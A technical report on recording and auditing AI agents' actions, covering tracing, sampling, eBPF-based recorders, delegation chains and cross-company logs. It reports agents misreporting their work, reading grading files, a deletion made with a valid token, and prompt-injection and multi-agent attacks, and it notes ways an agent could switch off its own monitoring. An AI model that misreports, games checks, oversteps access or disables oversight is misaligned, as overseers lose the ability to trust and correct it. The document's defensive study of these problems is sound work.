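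Supporting each new agent framework also takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of the work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

Engineers can also record a program without changing its source code. In October OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0 of a tool that does this for running Linux applications using eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the operating system's kernel. It starts by recording request rates, errors, delays and which services call which. From these records an engineer could learn that the agent had contacted the payment service, but probably not which model generated the payment request or what input it had processed beforehand.

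The last column of the table matters more for agents that can change their own code or settings, because instrumentation runs inside the program it records and such an agent can stop the recording. The supplier-payments agent has four tools, none of which can edit its code, so the danger is small. The danger is greater for a coding agent. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows that an ordinary editor setting turns on telemetry for the coding assistant VS Code Copilot, and an agent with permission to edit the settings file could presumably turn it off again. Coding agents also differ in what they export. Copilot produces traces, Codex produces logs and metrics, and Claude Code's support for traces was still in beta when the post appeared.

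Using both methods lets the company compare the two records and find gaps that neither would show alone. If the gateway logs 10,000 payments in a month and the traces contain 9,950, 50 payments came from sessions that the instrumentation missed.

### How much there is to store

The example session has 12 spans, so 10,000 sessions like it a month would produce 120,000 spans. If each span takes up about a kilobyte, that is about 120 megabytes of metadata a month.

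The text takes up more space. The five model calls take in 25,000 tokens in total and produce perhaps 500. At about four bytes a token, that is 102 kilobytes a session, or about 1 gigabyte a month. Storing the tool arguments and results again on the tool spans might add another 0.2 gigabytes. The total is about 1.3 gigabytes a month, or 16 a year. Even at a hypothetical price of $1 per gigabyte per month, keeping a full year of records would cost only about $16 a month. The token counts are invented but not excessive, and doubling them would change little. An example in *Monitor Every GenAI Token with Grafana and Azure Monitor* (Bertram, 2026) has an input of 8,400 tokens.

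Images could raise the estimate considerably. If each invoice is a half-megabyte scan and the program includes it in all four later prompts, the scans add 20 gigabytes a month. Storing each scan once and referring to it would cut that to 5 gigabytes.

Long sessions are the real problem, because the program sends the whole conversation again with every model call. If the first prompt has a tokens and each later one is b tokens longer, then n calls send

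n × a + b × n(n − 1)/2

tokens in total. Take a coding agent that makes 200 calls, starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 1,000 each time. It sends 21.9 million tokens, or 88 megabytes of text, in one session, and 10,000 such sessions would fill about 880 gigabytes. If the company stores only the new text from each call, the same sessions take up about 8.4 gigabytes. It should still save the full prompt whenever the program shortens the conversation, since otherwise nobody can tell which instructions the model could still see.

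### What sampling throws away

Companies often reduce the volume by sampling, or keeping only some of the traces. The simplest method is to decide at random whether to keep each trace as it begins. This works for a busy website, where an engineer can learn nearly as much about slow pages from a tenth of the visits as from all of them, but it is a poor way to find rare failures. Ten of the 10,000 payment sessions go wrong each month. If the company keeps 10% of traces, it should expect to keep only one of those ten, and there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that it keeps none.

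A sampler that decides at the start also has little information to use. OpenTelemetry recommends that programs supply the operation, provider, model and server address when a span begins, so that samplers can use them, but the list does not include the agent's ID. A company that wants to keep every trace from its payments agent and a tenth of all others should make sure its instrumentation sets the ID before the sampler decides.

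The collector can instead wait until a trace is complete before deciding whether to keep it. It can then keep every trace with an error, an unusual length or two payments. This takes more memory, and all the spans of a trace have to reach the same collector. It also misses failures that don't show up in the metadata, such as the session that paid a stranger.

Text in a separate store can survive sampling. OpenTelemetry recommends running the upload code whether or not the sampler keeps the span. But the reference to the text is on the span, so if the sampler drops the span, the company has the text and no easy way to find it. Saving the conversation ID with the text solves this.

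The company should keep all of the supplier-payments agent's traces, because storage costs so little. A company that has to sample should keep all the suspicious traces and a random share of the rest, and record what that share was. If it finds 3 bad sessions among the suspicious traces and 1 in a random 10% of the rest, its best estimate is 3 + 1/0.1 = 13 bad sessions. Without the random share, it would have counted only 3. The estimate is still very uncertain, because 10 of the 13 sessions are extrapolated from a single trace.

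## Recording an agent's effects from the operating system

Traces and gateway logs show what an agent's program requested, but they can miss what happened on the computer as a result. In the supplier-payments trace, `read_invoice` is a single span that lasts 0.3 seconds and succeeds. Suppose the function passes each attachment to a separate program that converts PDFs to text, and one night that program also opens a file of passwords and connects to an unknown server. The span would look the same as on any other night. But programs open files and make connections through the operating system, so the company can record both there.

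### What an agent reports and what the machine does

The agent's own summary of its work is the least complete record. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared summaries with logs of tool calls in 5,851 real coding sessions. The summaries referred to about one action in eleven, whether or not a person later had to correct the work. Many of these omissions are harmless, since a summary doesn't need to list every file the agent opened. The method also matched each statement to at most one action, so "I read the configuration files" would count as one action even if the agent had read twenty files. More worryingly, the summaries drifted towards the agent's original plan as its actions departed from it, which is when a reader most needs an accurate account.

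The frequency of false summaries is harder to measure. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge this, but they drew no conclusion because the model accepted 66 of the 99 statements they checked by hand, while the human reader accepted only 36. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes. The share of all sessions with inaccurate self-reporting could be much lower.

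Even a full log of tool calls leaves out what happens inside each call. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone has tampered with an agent's instructions so that it runs a script called `sync_cache.sh`. The agent's log contains one command that finished normally, but the system's log shows the script opening the user's private login key and then connecting to an outside server. In an ordinary run of the same task, a single logged step made 35 connections to look up seven titles. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that rules applied to tool calls have the same weakness, because they miss a forbidden command inside a script that the agent wrote earlier.

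An investigator who has only the system's log can see what happened but not why. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the agent's trace contains a successful "execute script" call and the system's log contains a command shell writing to a file. The trace gives the reason for the call but doesn't show its effect. To judge whether the write was legitimate, the investigator needs both records and needs to know that they describe the same action.

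### How eBPF records a program from outside

A Linux program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. With eBPF, which Linux has included since December 2014, an administrator can load a small program into the kernel and attach it to a hook. The kernel runs the small program each time it reaches that hook. Hooks include system calls and the start or end of a function, according to *eBPF Documentation*.

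Faulty code in the kernel can crash the whole machine, so a component called the verifier checks every eBPF program before it runs. According to the kernel's documentation, *eBPF verifier*, it first looks for loops and unreachable instructions, then simulates every path through the program and tracks what kind of value each register holds. If a program adds two memory addresses together, for example, the verifier stops treating the result as an address. Once a program passes, the kernel compiles it to machine code, as *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) explains. The verifier does not check that a recording program records the right things.

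Recording the agent's conversation with the model requires another method, because the agent's program encrypts messages before sending them. The program passes outgoing text to an encryption library such as OpenSSL through the function `SSL_write` and receives decrypted replies through `SSL_read`. An eBPF probe on these two functions copies outgoing text before encryption and replies after decryption. The probe works without changing the agent's code or routing its traffic through a gateway.

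The probe has to find the encryption functions to capture text. According to the documentation for eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29*, Claude Code and programs built on Node.js carry their own copy of the encryption library, so a probe on the system's shared copy captures nothing from them. AgentSight therefore searches the agent's program file for the functions. Alibaba Cloud's *How to use AgentSight* describes an eBPF tool with the same name, which requires version 2.1.113 or later of Claude Code when it is built with Bun, a JavaScript toolkit. An agent's automatic update could presumably stop the capture without causing an error, so the company should check after each update that the probe still captures text.

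### Matching system events to the model's replies

AgentSight records the model traffic and the system calls, then tries to connect them. A filter in the kernel first discards everything that did not come from the agent or from a program it started. AgentSight then uses three signals. Process ancestry connects an event to the agent through the chain of programs that started one another. Timing connects it to a model reply that arrived before it, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. Matching arguments connect the two when they share a detail, such as a filename that appears in the reply and then in a system call. If a model reply contains a request to open `invoice-4471.pdf` and a program started by the agent opens that file 200 milliseconds later, the event matches on all three signals.

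Zheng and colleagues tested this on a planted prompt injection. They told a coding agent to build a project whose instructions led to a web page with hidden text, and the agent ended up sending a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, which covered everything from fetching the page to sending the file. A person could read these in a few minutes. A second language model also read them and flagged the attack. But this was one attack that the researchers set up themselves, and they don't report how many links AgentSight gets wrong. Their claim that the three signals "definitively establish" causes is too strong.

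Wong and Chen (2026) explain in *ExecWeave* that a recorder that relies on timing to make such links can attribute one agent's actions to another when both run similar commands at about the same time. This could easily happen with supplier payments. Two sessions might each convert an invoice within the same half-second, under the same parent program. Only the filename would distinguish them, and many suppliers use the same one, `invoice.pdf`.

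ExecWeave tries to leave out doubtful links. It searches a window of at most three seconds for processes that match a command, makes a link only if exactly one matches, and marks that link as an inference. This worked when several candidates were visible. But when Wong and Chen removed the true process from the record and left one lookalike, ExecWeave could link the command to the lookalike.

A recorder that checks at intervals which processes are running, as ExecWeave's portable version does, can miss short-lived ones. In a test with 30 processes that each lasted about 16 milliseconds, it caught 18 when it checked every 20 milliseconds and none when it checked every half-second. An eBPF recorder is less likely to miss such processes because the kernel triggers it when the event occurs, however briefly the process runs.

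### Effects that appear hours later

AgentSight's signals cannot connect an agent to something that happens long after the agent has finished. An agent might write a script and schedule it to run an hour later. The computer's scheduler then starts the script, so the filter discards the script's events because the agent did not start that process. The time window has also closed by then.

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by labelling whatever the agent touches. When a probe recognises a new prompt to the model, AgentLoupe assigns a numbered label to the part of the program that sent it. Any process which that part starts inherits the label. If a labelled process writes to a file, the file gets the label too, and so does any process that later opens or runs the file. Network connections carry labels in a similar way. The scheduled script therefore still has its label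 when the scheduler starts it, and every event it causes can be traced to one exchange with the model.

Bao and colleagues tried this on two cases. In the first, AgentLoupe linked a scheduled script and its later network connection to the request that had created the script. In the second, an agent wrote a malicious instruction into a project file, and a separate session read the file and followed the instruction. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. They say AgentSight would have missed both links. That seems right given how AgentSight works, but they leave a direct comparison on such cases to future work.

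The main risk is that labels spread too far. If the payments agent adds one line to a log that many programs share, every program that opens the log afterwards could pick up the label, even if it never uses that line. Over time, many unrelated processes might appear to descend from one invoice. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label with each independent prompt and keeping only a reference to the old one. It also stops older labels from replacing newer ones, and users can set labels to expire or choose to exclude noisy files. Bao and colleagues say they have not measured how often labels spread where they shouldn't or fail to spread where they should. Until someone does, a label is a good reason to investigate a process but weak evidence that an agent was responsible.

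*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method but does not read the model traffic, so its marks show that an agent was involved but not which exchange was responsible. When a process ends, Agent-Warden also passes the process's mark to its parent process, whether or not the parent used the result. This keeps very short-lived programs connected to the agent but also creates some false links. In a scripted test, the expected chain of events appeared in all 30 runs of each version on each of two kinds of processor.

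Agent-Warden's marks on files disappear when the computer restarts, and may disappear when it runs short of memory. AgentLoupe also keeps its labels in the kernel's memory, so a restart would presumably erase them too. An investigator could still find which exchange wrote a file in AgentLoupe's saved event log, and continue tracing by hand. Agent-Warden also misses files that a program reads by mapping them into memory, because mapping bypasses the usual read and write calls.

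### Recording a trial run in a sealed machine

AgentSpy is better suited to testing an agent than to monitoring one in production. It runs the agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine that starts from the same state each time, and records system calls and network traffic until the agent finishes. It uses the Linux audit system and the network monitor Zeek to analyze reliability, and Falco, which checks system calls against rules, to analyze security.

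The reliability analysis reduces each run to a list of the commands the agent ran, the files it used and the hosts it contacted, with a count for each. Bühler and colleagues draw this as a star, with the run in the middle. To compare two runs, AgentSpy converts the counts to proportions within each type and calculates

similarity = Σ min(a, b) / Σ max(a, b)

where a and b are the proportions for one item in the two runs. It then averages the results for commands, files and hosts. Suppose a normal payments session contacts the mailbox, the supplier database, the verification agent and the payment service once each, so that each has a proportion of 1/4. A session that skips verification has three hosts at 1/3 each. The similarity for hosts is 0.75/1.25, or 0.6, which is low enough to notice. But the calculation ignores order, so a session that pays first and verifies afterwards would score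 a perfect 1. An investigator would have to go back to the timestamps in the log to see the difference.

Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times with each of three models. In 92.2% of comparisons, three runs of the same task were more alike than a set that included runs of another task. This was a fairly easy test, because they chose the other task whose instructions differed most.

In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed the task's tests. Two of the researchers read AgentSpy's results for these combinations and found activity unrelated to the task in 16, or 18.2%. In six, the agent had read the files used to grade it. Some of the other judgements seem harsh. One flagged agent had searched the web while checking whether some citations were real, which many people would consider sensible. A combination also counted if only one of its three runs included unrelated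 activity, so the share of individual runs with such activity is probably lower.

In the security analysis, an agent received tasks with malicious scripts attached. It carried out the harmful behaviour in 18 of 25 runs, and AgentSpy's rules detected 14 of those. The four they missed all involved a script that changed a setting inside the agent's own workspace, where the rules allow changes, and the setting would do harm only later. The rules raised no alerts in the other 32 runs. With so few runs, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as about 9%, which would mean about 900 false alerts in a month of 10,000 payment sessions.

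Whenever its provider releases a new model version, the payments company could run the agent on a few dozen sample invoices and use AgentSpy to look for hosts and files that did not appear before. AgentSpy applies its rules after a run ends, so it would not stop a live payment.

### How much recording slows an agent down

The first three rows below give figures for three tasks: understanding a code repository, writing code and compiling a program.

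| Recorder | Extra running time | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSight, measured by Zheng and colleagues | 3.4%, 4.9%, 0.4% | Three runs per task |
| AgentSight, measured by Bao and colleagues | 4.5%, 2.5%, 1.7% | Five runs per task |
| AgentLoupe | 4.5%, 8.0%, 7.7% | Five runs per task |
| Agent-Warden | 0.2% to 3.5% | 90 rounds of artificial file and process activity |
| ExecWeave's portable version | 62% to 409% | 10 to 30 pairs of runs, heavy on files and processes |

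The AgentSight paper's abstract gives the overhead as less than 3%, which is true of the average, 2.9%, but not of every task. The second set of measurements has the same average, but the overhead is spread differently across tasks. Writing code has the highest overhead in one set and a middling overhead in the other, so the differences between tasks may be mostly noise. AgentLoupe's measurements are noisy too, since compiling took 0.1% less time with the recorder on and labelling off than with no recorder at all. With labelling on, compiling took 7.7% longer than with no recorder, so labelling accounts for nearly all of the overhead on that task.

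eunomia-bpf's documentation turns the AgentSight figure into "less than 3% CPU overhead", but Zheng and colleagues measured completion time. An agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, and a recorder can do a lot of extra work in the meantime without delaying the result. A company with many agents on one server should measure processor use separately.

The AgentSpy paper says that monitoring adds no significant overhead, but its test could detect only large effects. Each comparison had ten runs with monitoring and ten without, and the agents' running times varied so much that 8 of the 12 medians were lower with monitoring on, while one was 32% higher. The paper calculates that detecting the observed differences would have taken between 30 and 18,200 runs per condition.

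For supplier payments, even AgentLoupe's 8% overhead would add only about a second to a 12.9-second session. ActPlane, which blocks actions as well as recording them, adds 1.9% on agent tasks and up to 8.4% when compiling the Linux kernel, so enforcement need not add much more overhead than recording. ExecWeave's figures come from short jobs that do little except create files and processes, and it would probably slow a typical agent less. Its overhead is still high enough that it suits investigations rather than permanent use.

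### Where the recording stops

A recorder on the company's computer cannot capture what happens on someone else's. It can show that the payments agent connected to the payment service and, if it captures the text, what the agent sent, but not what the service then did. Three of the agent's four tools deal with outside systems or databases, so the company would gain less from this kind of recording than it would with a coding agent, which does most of its work on local files. At PocketOS, a recorder on a Linux machine could have shown the agent opening the file that held the access token, but only the hosting company could have recorded the deletion. When an agent runs entirely on a vendor's servers, as those inside purchased software do, the company cannot attach a probe to the kernel.

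Most of these tools also work fully only on Linux, but many of the hardest-to-find agents run on employees' Windows and Mac laptops. On those systems, AgentSight instead reads session files that the agents write, so its record is no longer independent of the agents. eunomia-bpf says that eBPF cannot trace the coding tool Cursor at all. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) lists Event Tracing for Windows and Sysmon as ways to record system events on Windows. Someone still has to connect those events to the agent's actions, ideally by having the agent's program pass an identifier to every tool it starts.

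Independence also depends on permissions. Loading AgentSight's probes requires administrator rights, and an agent with the same rights could presumably remove the probes. AgentSight can run the agent as an ordinary user and give only the probes higher rights, and the company should maintain that separation.

The captured text needs as much protection as anything the agent handles. It can include prompts, replies, file contents and request headers, and headers often contain the API key. For the payments agent, it would include suppliers' bank details. By default, AgentSight's `record` command saves the captured text in the folder where the user started it, which the agent may well be able to read. Alibaba Cloud's tool serves its dashboard on all of the server's network interfaces, though visitors need a login token and the firewall has to let them through.

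Alibaba Cloud's tool captures traffic only for the internet domains on a list. By default, the list covers Alibaba's own model service and OpenAI, so a company that uses another provider would capture none of that provider's text until it added the domain. Once the tool's records reach 200 megabytes, it starts deleting the oldest. The payments agent produces about a gigabyte of model text a month, so the company running it would start losing records in under a week unless it raised the limit.

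If the payments agent's gateway already stores the text of its model calls, the company could leave the text probes off and record only system calls. Without text from the probes, AgentLoupe can't create its labels, so the company would have to link events to model replies by time and process. That seems reasonable for an agent that starts few programs of its own, but less so for a coding agent that writes and schedules scripts.

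## Following an action across several agents and companies

The call to the other company's verification agent takes 4.1 of the 12.9 seconds in the supplier-payments trace, longer than any other step, but it appears as a single span with nothing beneath it. The payments company can see that its agent asked a question and received an answer. If the answer was wrong, someone has to find the right entry in the other company's records to learn why.

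### How a trace ID passes from one service to the next

Most tracing software passes IDs between programs using Trace Context, a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). The calling program adds a header like this one to its request:

```
traceparent: 00-8f3a61c2d94e4b07a5512e6cf0b87d13-b91c40e72da6f358-01
```

The header contains a version number, the trace ID, the ID of the caller's span and a flag that indicates whether the caller is recording the trace. The receiving program keeps the trace ID, gives its own span a new ID and records the caller's span as the parent. If it then calls a third program, it sends the same trace ID and its own span's ID, so one trace can cover many machines.

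The chain breaks at the first program that does not copy the header, because the next program starts a new trace. This can easily happen between agents, since an agent's framework may copy the header into tool calls but not into A2A messages, or a task may lose the header while waiting in a queue for another program. A company may also replace the trace IDs on outside requests, because anyone can put any ID in a header.

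*Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system with this gap. Five of its agents record their model and tool calls using OpenTelemetry, but each writes its own log, and they don't pass the trace ID to each other over A2A. To follow one request, an engineer has to join the logs of all the agents it reached. These agents help engineers monitor other software, so the gap is probably common in systems whose builders think less about monitoring.

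A shared trace ID would let the payments company and the verification company match their records of one call, but they still might not know who had authorised it. Sharma and Shah (2026) point out in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* that a span for a call does not necessarily identify the person's objective or the authority behind the call.

### Why the delegation chain is a different graph

A trace links events by cause, while a delegation chain links grants of authority. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, define a delegation as a lasting grant from a person or service to an agent, with a scope that does not depend on any single trace. The payments example involves at least three:

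| Grant | Given by | Given to | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Head of accounts payable | Payments agent | Pay valid invoices up to a limit |
| 2 | Payments agent, under grant 1 | Verification agent | Check one supplier's bank details |
| 3 | A manager at the other company | Verification agent | Look up bank-account records |

Grant 1 produces about 10,000 traces a month, one per session. If the trace ID reached the other company, the trace of a single invoice would include work done under all three grants.

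The difference matters if, for example, the head of accounts payable set the limit too high. The company then needs to find every payment under grant 1, across thousands of traces. It may also want to find the checks under grant 2, since they came from the same authority. The lookups under grant 3 are in the same traces, but the head of accounts payable never authorised them and cannot revoke them.

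Suppose the treasurer also asks the payments agent to pay a batch of overdue invoices. The agent pays two suppliers within a minute, one under the treasurer's grant and one under grant 1. The payment service logs the agent's account, the time and the amount for each payment, but not the grant, so the log would look the same if the two grants were swapped. Mishra and Sharad prove more generally that if a log doesn't record the grant, no analysis of the log can recover how two or more events were divided between two grants.

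The proof's conclusion is almost the same as its assumption. In practice, an investigator who had the text of the treasurer's request could probably work out which payment it covered. But instrumentation omits request text by default, and reading it for thousands of sessions would be slow.

A conversation ID connects only the calls in one session. The verification agent has its own sessions, and a retry may start another. The ID also doesn't show that grant 2 came from grant 1.

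Mishra and Sharad simulated several kinds of workflow to test how much the usual methods miss. Grouping events by trace recovered a median of 6% of a grant's events when agents did lookups in parallel, and 4% when they retried failed steps. Grouping events that happened close together typically recovered all of them, but the recovery score ignores any events wrongly included from other grants. Mishra and Sharad chose how often grants overlapped and trace IDs went missing, so the results show that the problem can be severe but not how severe it usually is.

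The proposed remedy is a gateway that gives each grant an ID and links that ID to the login of the person who issued the grant. The gateway attaches the ID to every call made under the grant. When an agent passes on part of its authority, the gateway records which grant the new grant came from. It marks calls with no known grant as "unknown" instead of leaving the field blank. In the simulation, this method recovered every event that passed through the gateway, but that result was almost guaranteed because the same gateway recorded the correct answers.

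The method adds little overhead. In a small test, it added 247 bytes to each event and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. At that size, the payments agent's 120,000 spans a month would add about 30 megabytes of data. Tracking every call is harder, because calls that bypass the gateway get no ID and the verification agent runs behind another company's systems.

*SARC* (2026) proposes recording more about each action, including the whole chain of people and agents involved, which agent chose the action, which agent carried it out, and the authority they all shared. Separately recording which agent chose the action would help in cases like the refund process in the first section, where one agent's mistake appeared in another agent's log.

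### The attribution gap

Without a record of the grant, a company's logs can contain calls that used valid credentials and passed every check, but that nobody can tie to a task a person authorised. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) call this the attribution gap. They consider such a call more dangerous than one without credentials, because it looks legitimate. The deletion at PocketOS, which the agent made with a valid token, is a good example.

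Surapani and colleagues report that only 28% of organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance survey for Strata could trace agent actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. They infer that, if the survey is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack accountability. That seems too pessimistic, since the other 72% would include a company that could trace actions in nine out of ten environments.

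*Auditable Agents* (2026) defines attribution completeness as the share of actions for which an investigator can recover the full chain of responsibility. A company can estimate its own from a random sample. If the payments company picked 100 payments at random and could trace 90 of them to the person who authorised them, its completeness would be about 90%, with a plausible range of 83% to 94%.

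Even a complete delegation chain does not show that a payment should have been made. If an agent pays a fake invoice, the chain still leads properly back to the head of accounts payable. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend a separate graph of where information came from and where it went. An investigator needs the chain to find out who let the agent make payments and the graph to find out which email led to this payment.

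### Finding the agent responsible

*Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much linked records help an investigator identify the agent that caused a harmful outcome. It used three protocols: A2A; the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which lets agents in different organisations find and authenticate each other without a central service; and the Bot Coordination Service (BCS), which routes everything through a central server.

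The researchers built 975 pairs of tasks, 325 for each protocol, spread evenly across healthcare, finance, logistics, research and travel. Both tasks in a pair have the same goal, agents, tools and starting data, but in the malicious version, one participant with ordinary permissions changes one thing it is entitled to publish or send. It might misrepresent its role or abilities, send a task to the wrong place, claim authority it lacks, or reuse an old record. They ran both tasks in every pair with each of three models, for 5,850 runs.

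One case closely resembles the supplier-payments example. A vendor's record lists a change of bank account as unauthorised, so the old account, 0316, should stay in use. A coordinating agent must find the service that holds this record. Another participant, Harbor Supplier Services, rewrites its public profile to look like that service, and the coordinator chooses it. Harbor reports that the change is authorised, and the payment agent, following its usual rule, switches to account 8841. Harbor uses its real identity and sends valid messages throughout.

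Attacks often achieved their immediate aim in more than 90% of runs, but the share of those that affected the outcome ranged from 7.1% to 100%. On ANP, content with false claims of authority nearly always reached the next agent but changed the outcome in fewer than one in five cases, apparently because later agents asked for evidence. Attacks that redirected a task achieved their immediate aim less often on ANP and BCS, but at least 92.7% of those that did changed the outcome. A company that measured only how often attacks achieved their immediate aim would therefore misjudge which ones pose the most risk.

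To test attribution, Liu and colleagues gave a language model two versions of the records from each harmful run and asked it to name the agent responsible. One version was the protocol's native log. The other added links between the choice of a participant, the message it delivered, the agent that used the message and the change that followed. They scored each answer as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the named agents that were responsible and R is the share of the responsible agents that the model named. If the model named the guilty agent and one innocent one, P would be 1/2, R would be 1 and the score would be 67%. The average score, which the researchers call Audit-F1, rose from 29.7% with native logs to 95.5% with linked records.

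| Protocol | Native logs | Linked records | What the native logs lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | 20.0% | 100.0% | Why the coordinator chose an agent, where messages really went and what they led to |
| ANP | 0.0% | 93.9% | Which agent used a result, and what happened next |
| BCS | 69.0% | 92.6% | Whether an agent in the session had authority for its role |

The A2A logs recorded individual exchanges in detail. In one case, a $50,000 transfer needed approval from a compliance agent. Another agent suggested a different address, and the coordinator treated the suggestion as an instruction. An unauthorised agent then supplied the assessment that approved the transfer. The native log recorded the messages and the approval but did not connect the address to the suggestion.

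ANP's logs were good for diagnosing failed logins and connections, but not for tracing actions across agents. BCS did much better because its central server records who belongs to each session and where it sends each message. But BCS scored only 11.1% on attacks in which a participant misrepresented its role. The log showed that the participant had joined the session, but not why it was given that role. Adding that information raised the score to 88.9%. Several of the researchers work at Ant Group, which created BCS, though that does not explain the low score on these attacks.

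A company should not expect 95.5% in practice, because the researchers ran all the agents themselves and could record both sides of every exchange. The model also examined only runs in which they knew a participant had caused harm. The native scores may be lower than a well-instrumented company would get, since a company that captures content would already have some of the added records, such as its own agents' outputs. The researchers compared the two versions only as wholes, so the results don't show which link to add first. For supplier payments, a sensible start would be to record why the agent chose that verification service, exactly which answer it used and which payment followed.

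Liu and colleagues also tested a guard that checks at each hand-off whether a message has the authority for its proposed use. On the finance tasks, the guard cut the share of attacks that achieved their immediate aim from 86.1% to 53.8%, and the share that affected the outcome from 65.5% to 31.2%. It also lowered the completion rate for legitimate work from about 99.8% to 95.1%.

### Signed hand-offs

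The linked records in Agent-Canary-Mas depend on someone who can observe every agent. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) propose a protocol for agents that belong to different operators and have no central controller. They call the result a Verified Execution Trace.

The user first signs a message containing the task, a deadline and a list of the agents allowed to work on it. Each agent does part of the work, then signs a message containing its result, the work that remains and the name of the next agent. The message also includes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the previous message, so altering or removing a step later breaks the chain of hashes. The next agent checks the signatures, the deadline and its own place on the list before it continues. At the end, the user receives all the messages and can pass them to an auditor.

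The auditor is a program that checks the signatures and hashes, then has a language model read the steps and name the agent that misbehaved. Laws and colleagues tested it on 13 kinds of attack in teams of four agents. Its list of suspects included the guilty agent 98% of the time, and the model took an average of 3.33 seconds. In four kinds of attack, the receiving agent detected the tampering during the task, but the evidence pointed to both sender and receiver, because an outsider cannot tell from a failed signature whether the sender sent a bad message or the receiver is making a false accusation. The auditor's precision was 83% when a list of two suspects that included the guilty agent was counted as half right.

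Checking the signatures took only milliseconds, while a typical task with the stronger model took about 45 seconds. The larger drawbacks are that both companies have to adopt the protocol and that each agent receives the whole trace so far. The verification company would therefore see the payments agent's earlier steps, possibly including the invoice, when it only needed the bank details.

The 98% comes from tests in which the researchers told the auditor that an attack had taken place, and the auditor always flags an agent. If the payments company ran it on all 10,000 sessions a month, 10 of which contained attacks, it would wrongly flag an agent in the other 9,990. It is suited to investigating sessions that the company already has reason to suspect. Its lowest score, 83%, was for attacks in which an agent passed on a false intermediate result, which is what a dishonest verification agent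 would do.

A signature proves that the verification agent sent the answer "verified", but not that it looked anything up. The protocol's guarantees also assume that malicious agents do not work together. This is a serious limitation for payments, because a fraudster might well control both the fake supplier and the agent that vouches for it.

### Joining the logs of two companies

Companies can instead keep separate logs and agree in advance how to join them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, recommends this for companies whose agents work together under shared rules. The companies need a common way to identify each agent and the organisation answerable for it. Each company signs the records of its own agents' actions, and the joined log must reveal any later alteration.

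For each bank-details check, the verification company might record the following and send a signed copy to the payments company as a receipt:

| Field | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Request ID and trace ID | Which payment session asked for the check |
| Grant ID | Under whose authority the payments agent asked |
| Keyed hash of the account number | Whether the agent later paid the account that the other company had checked |
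| Source and date of the bank record | Whether the answer relied on old information |
| Answer, time and agent version | What the verification agent returned, and which version produced it |

The companies would have to share the key for the hash. If the verification agent relied on an out-of-date record, as in the first section's example, the payments company could spot the error from the date on the receipt without access to any other records.

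A receipt can still be false. Reid and colleagues note that signing a record commits the company to its account of an action but does not prove that the action took place. The commitment is still useful because the company cannot easily change its account later.

Nobody seems to have shown that this works at scale. Reid and colleagues recommend a framework but don't test it, and they warn that agent vendors may adopt incompatible standards and that no institution is clearly responsible for connecting them. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and similarly concluded that existing ways to trace authority work fairly well inside one organisation but fail between organisations, because they assume that one party holds all the records. Two companies that deal with each other regularly could agree on five fields without waiting for a standard, but a company with fifty such partners could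 end up with a different format for each.

### What would make a supplier share its records

Storage would not be much of an obstacle, since receipts for 10,000 checks a month would take up 10 megabytes at a kilobyte each. The verification company is more likely to worry that its records could reveal other customers' data, how its agent works, or mistakes it might have to pay for.

The payments company can ease some of these worries by asking only for a receipt for each check, which reveals little about other customers. The full records could stay where they are unless there is an incident, and then go to an independent auditor instead of the customer.

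Self-interest should also encourage companies to share records. Without records from both sides, a verification company that did its job would struggle to prove it in a dispute over a bad payment. But a company that expects the records to show it was at fault has a strong reason to withhold them, so voluntary sharing would tend to fail when the payments company most needs it.

The companies should settle the matter in their contract before the first request. A useful term would make the verification company pay for losses from a wrong answer unless it can produce the receipt and the bank record behind it. The payments company can also set its gateway to treat any answer without a valid receipt as unverified and send the payment to a person for review. The reviews take staff time, but they give the verification company's customers a reason to prefer a competitor that issues receipts.

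A small customer of a large provider may have to accept standard terms, but it might do better in a marketplace whose operator sets the rules for everyone. Reid and colleagues recommend that such shared environments require participants to report incidents to one another, and an operator could also require signed records as a condition of entry. This works only if the operator will turn away companies that refuse, including big ones. The open internet may have no operator, and a company may not know who is behind the agent it is dealing with. A payments agent should not rely on an agent whose owner is unknown to confirm a bank account, however good the payments agent's own logs are.

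## Keeping records that are complete, trustworthy and lawful

Settling a dispute long after the payment may require a receipt from the verification company or a trace from the payments agent. By then somebody may have lost or altered part of the record, and data-protection law may have required the company to delete another part.

### Five conditions for an audit

The April 2026 paper *Auditable Agents*, which proposed the attribution measure described in the previous section, calls an agent system auditable if an auditor can use its records to work out what the system did, whether it followed the rules and who was responsible. The paper sets out five conditions for auditability and gives metrics for each.

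| Condition | Main metric | Payments example |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | Action coverage rate: the share of relevant actions that appear in the record | Traces for 9,950 of 10,000 payments give 99.5% |
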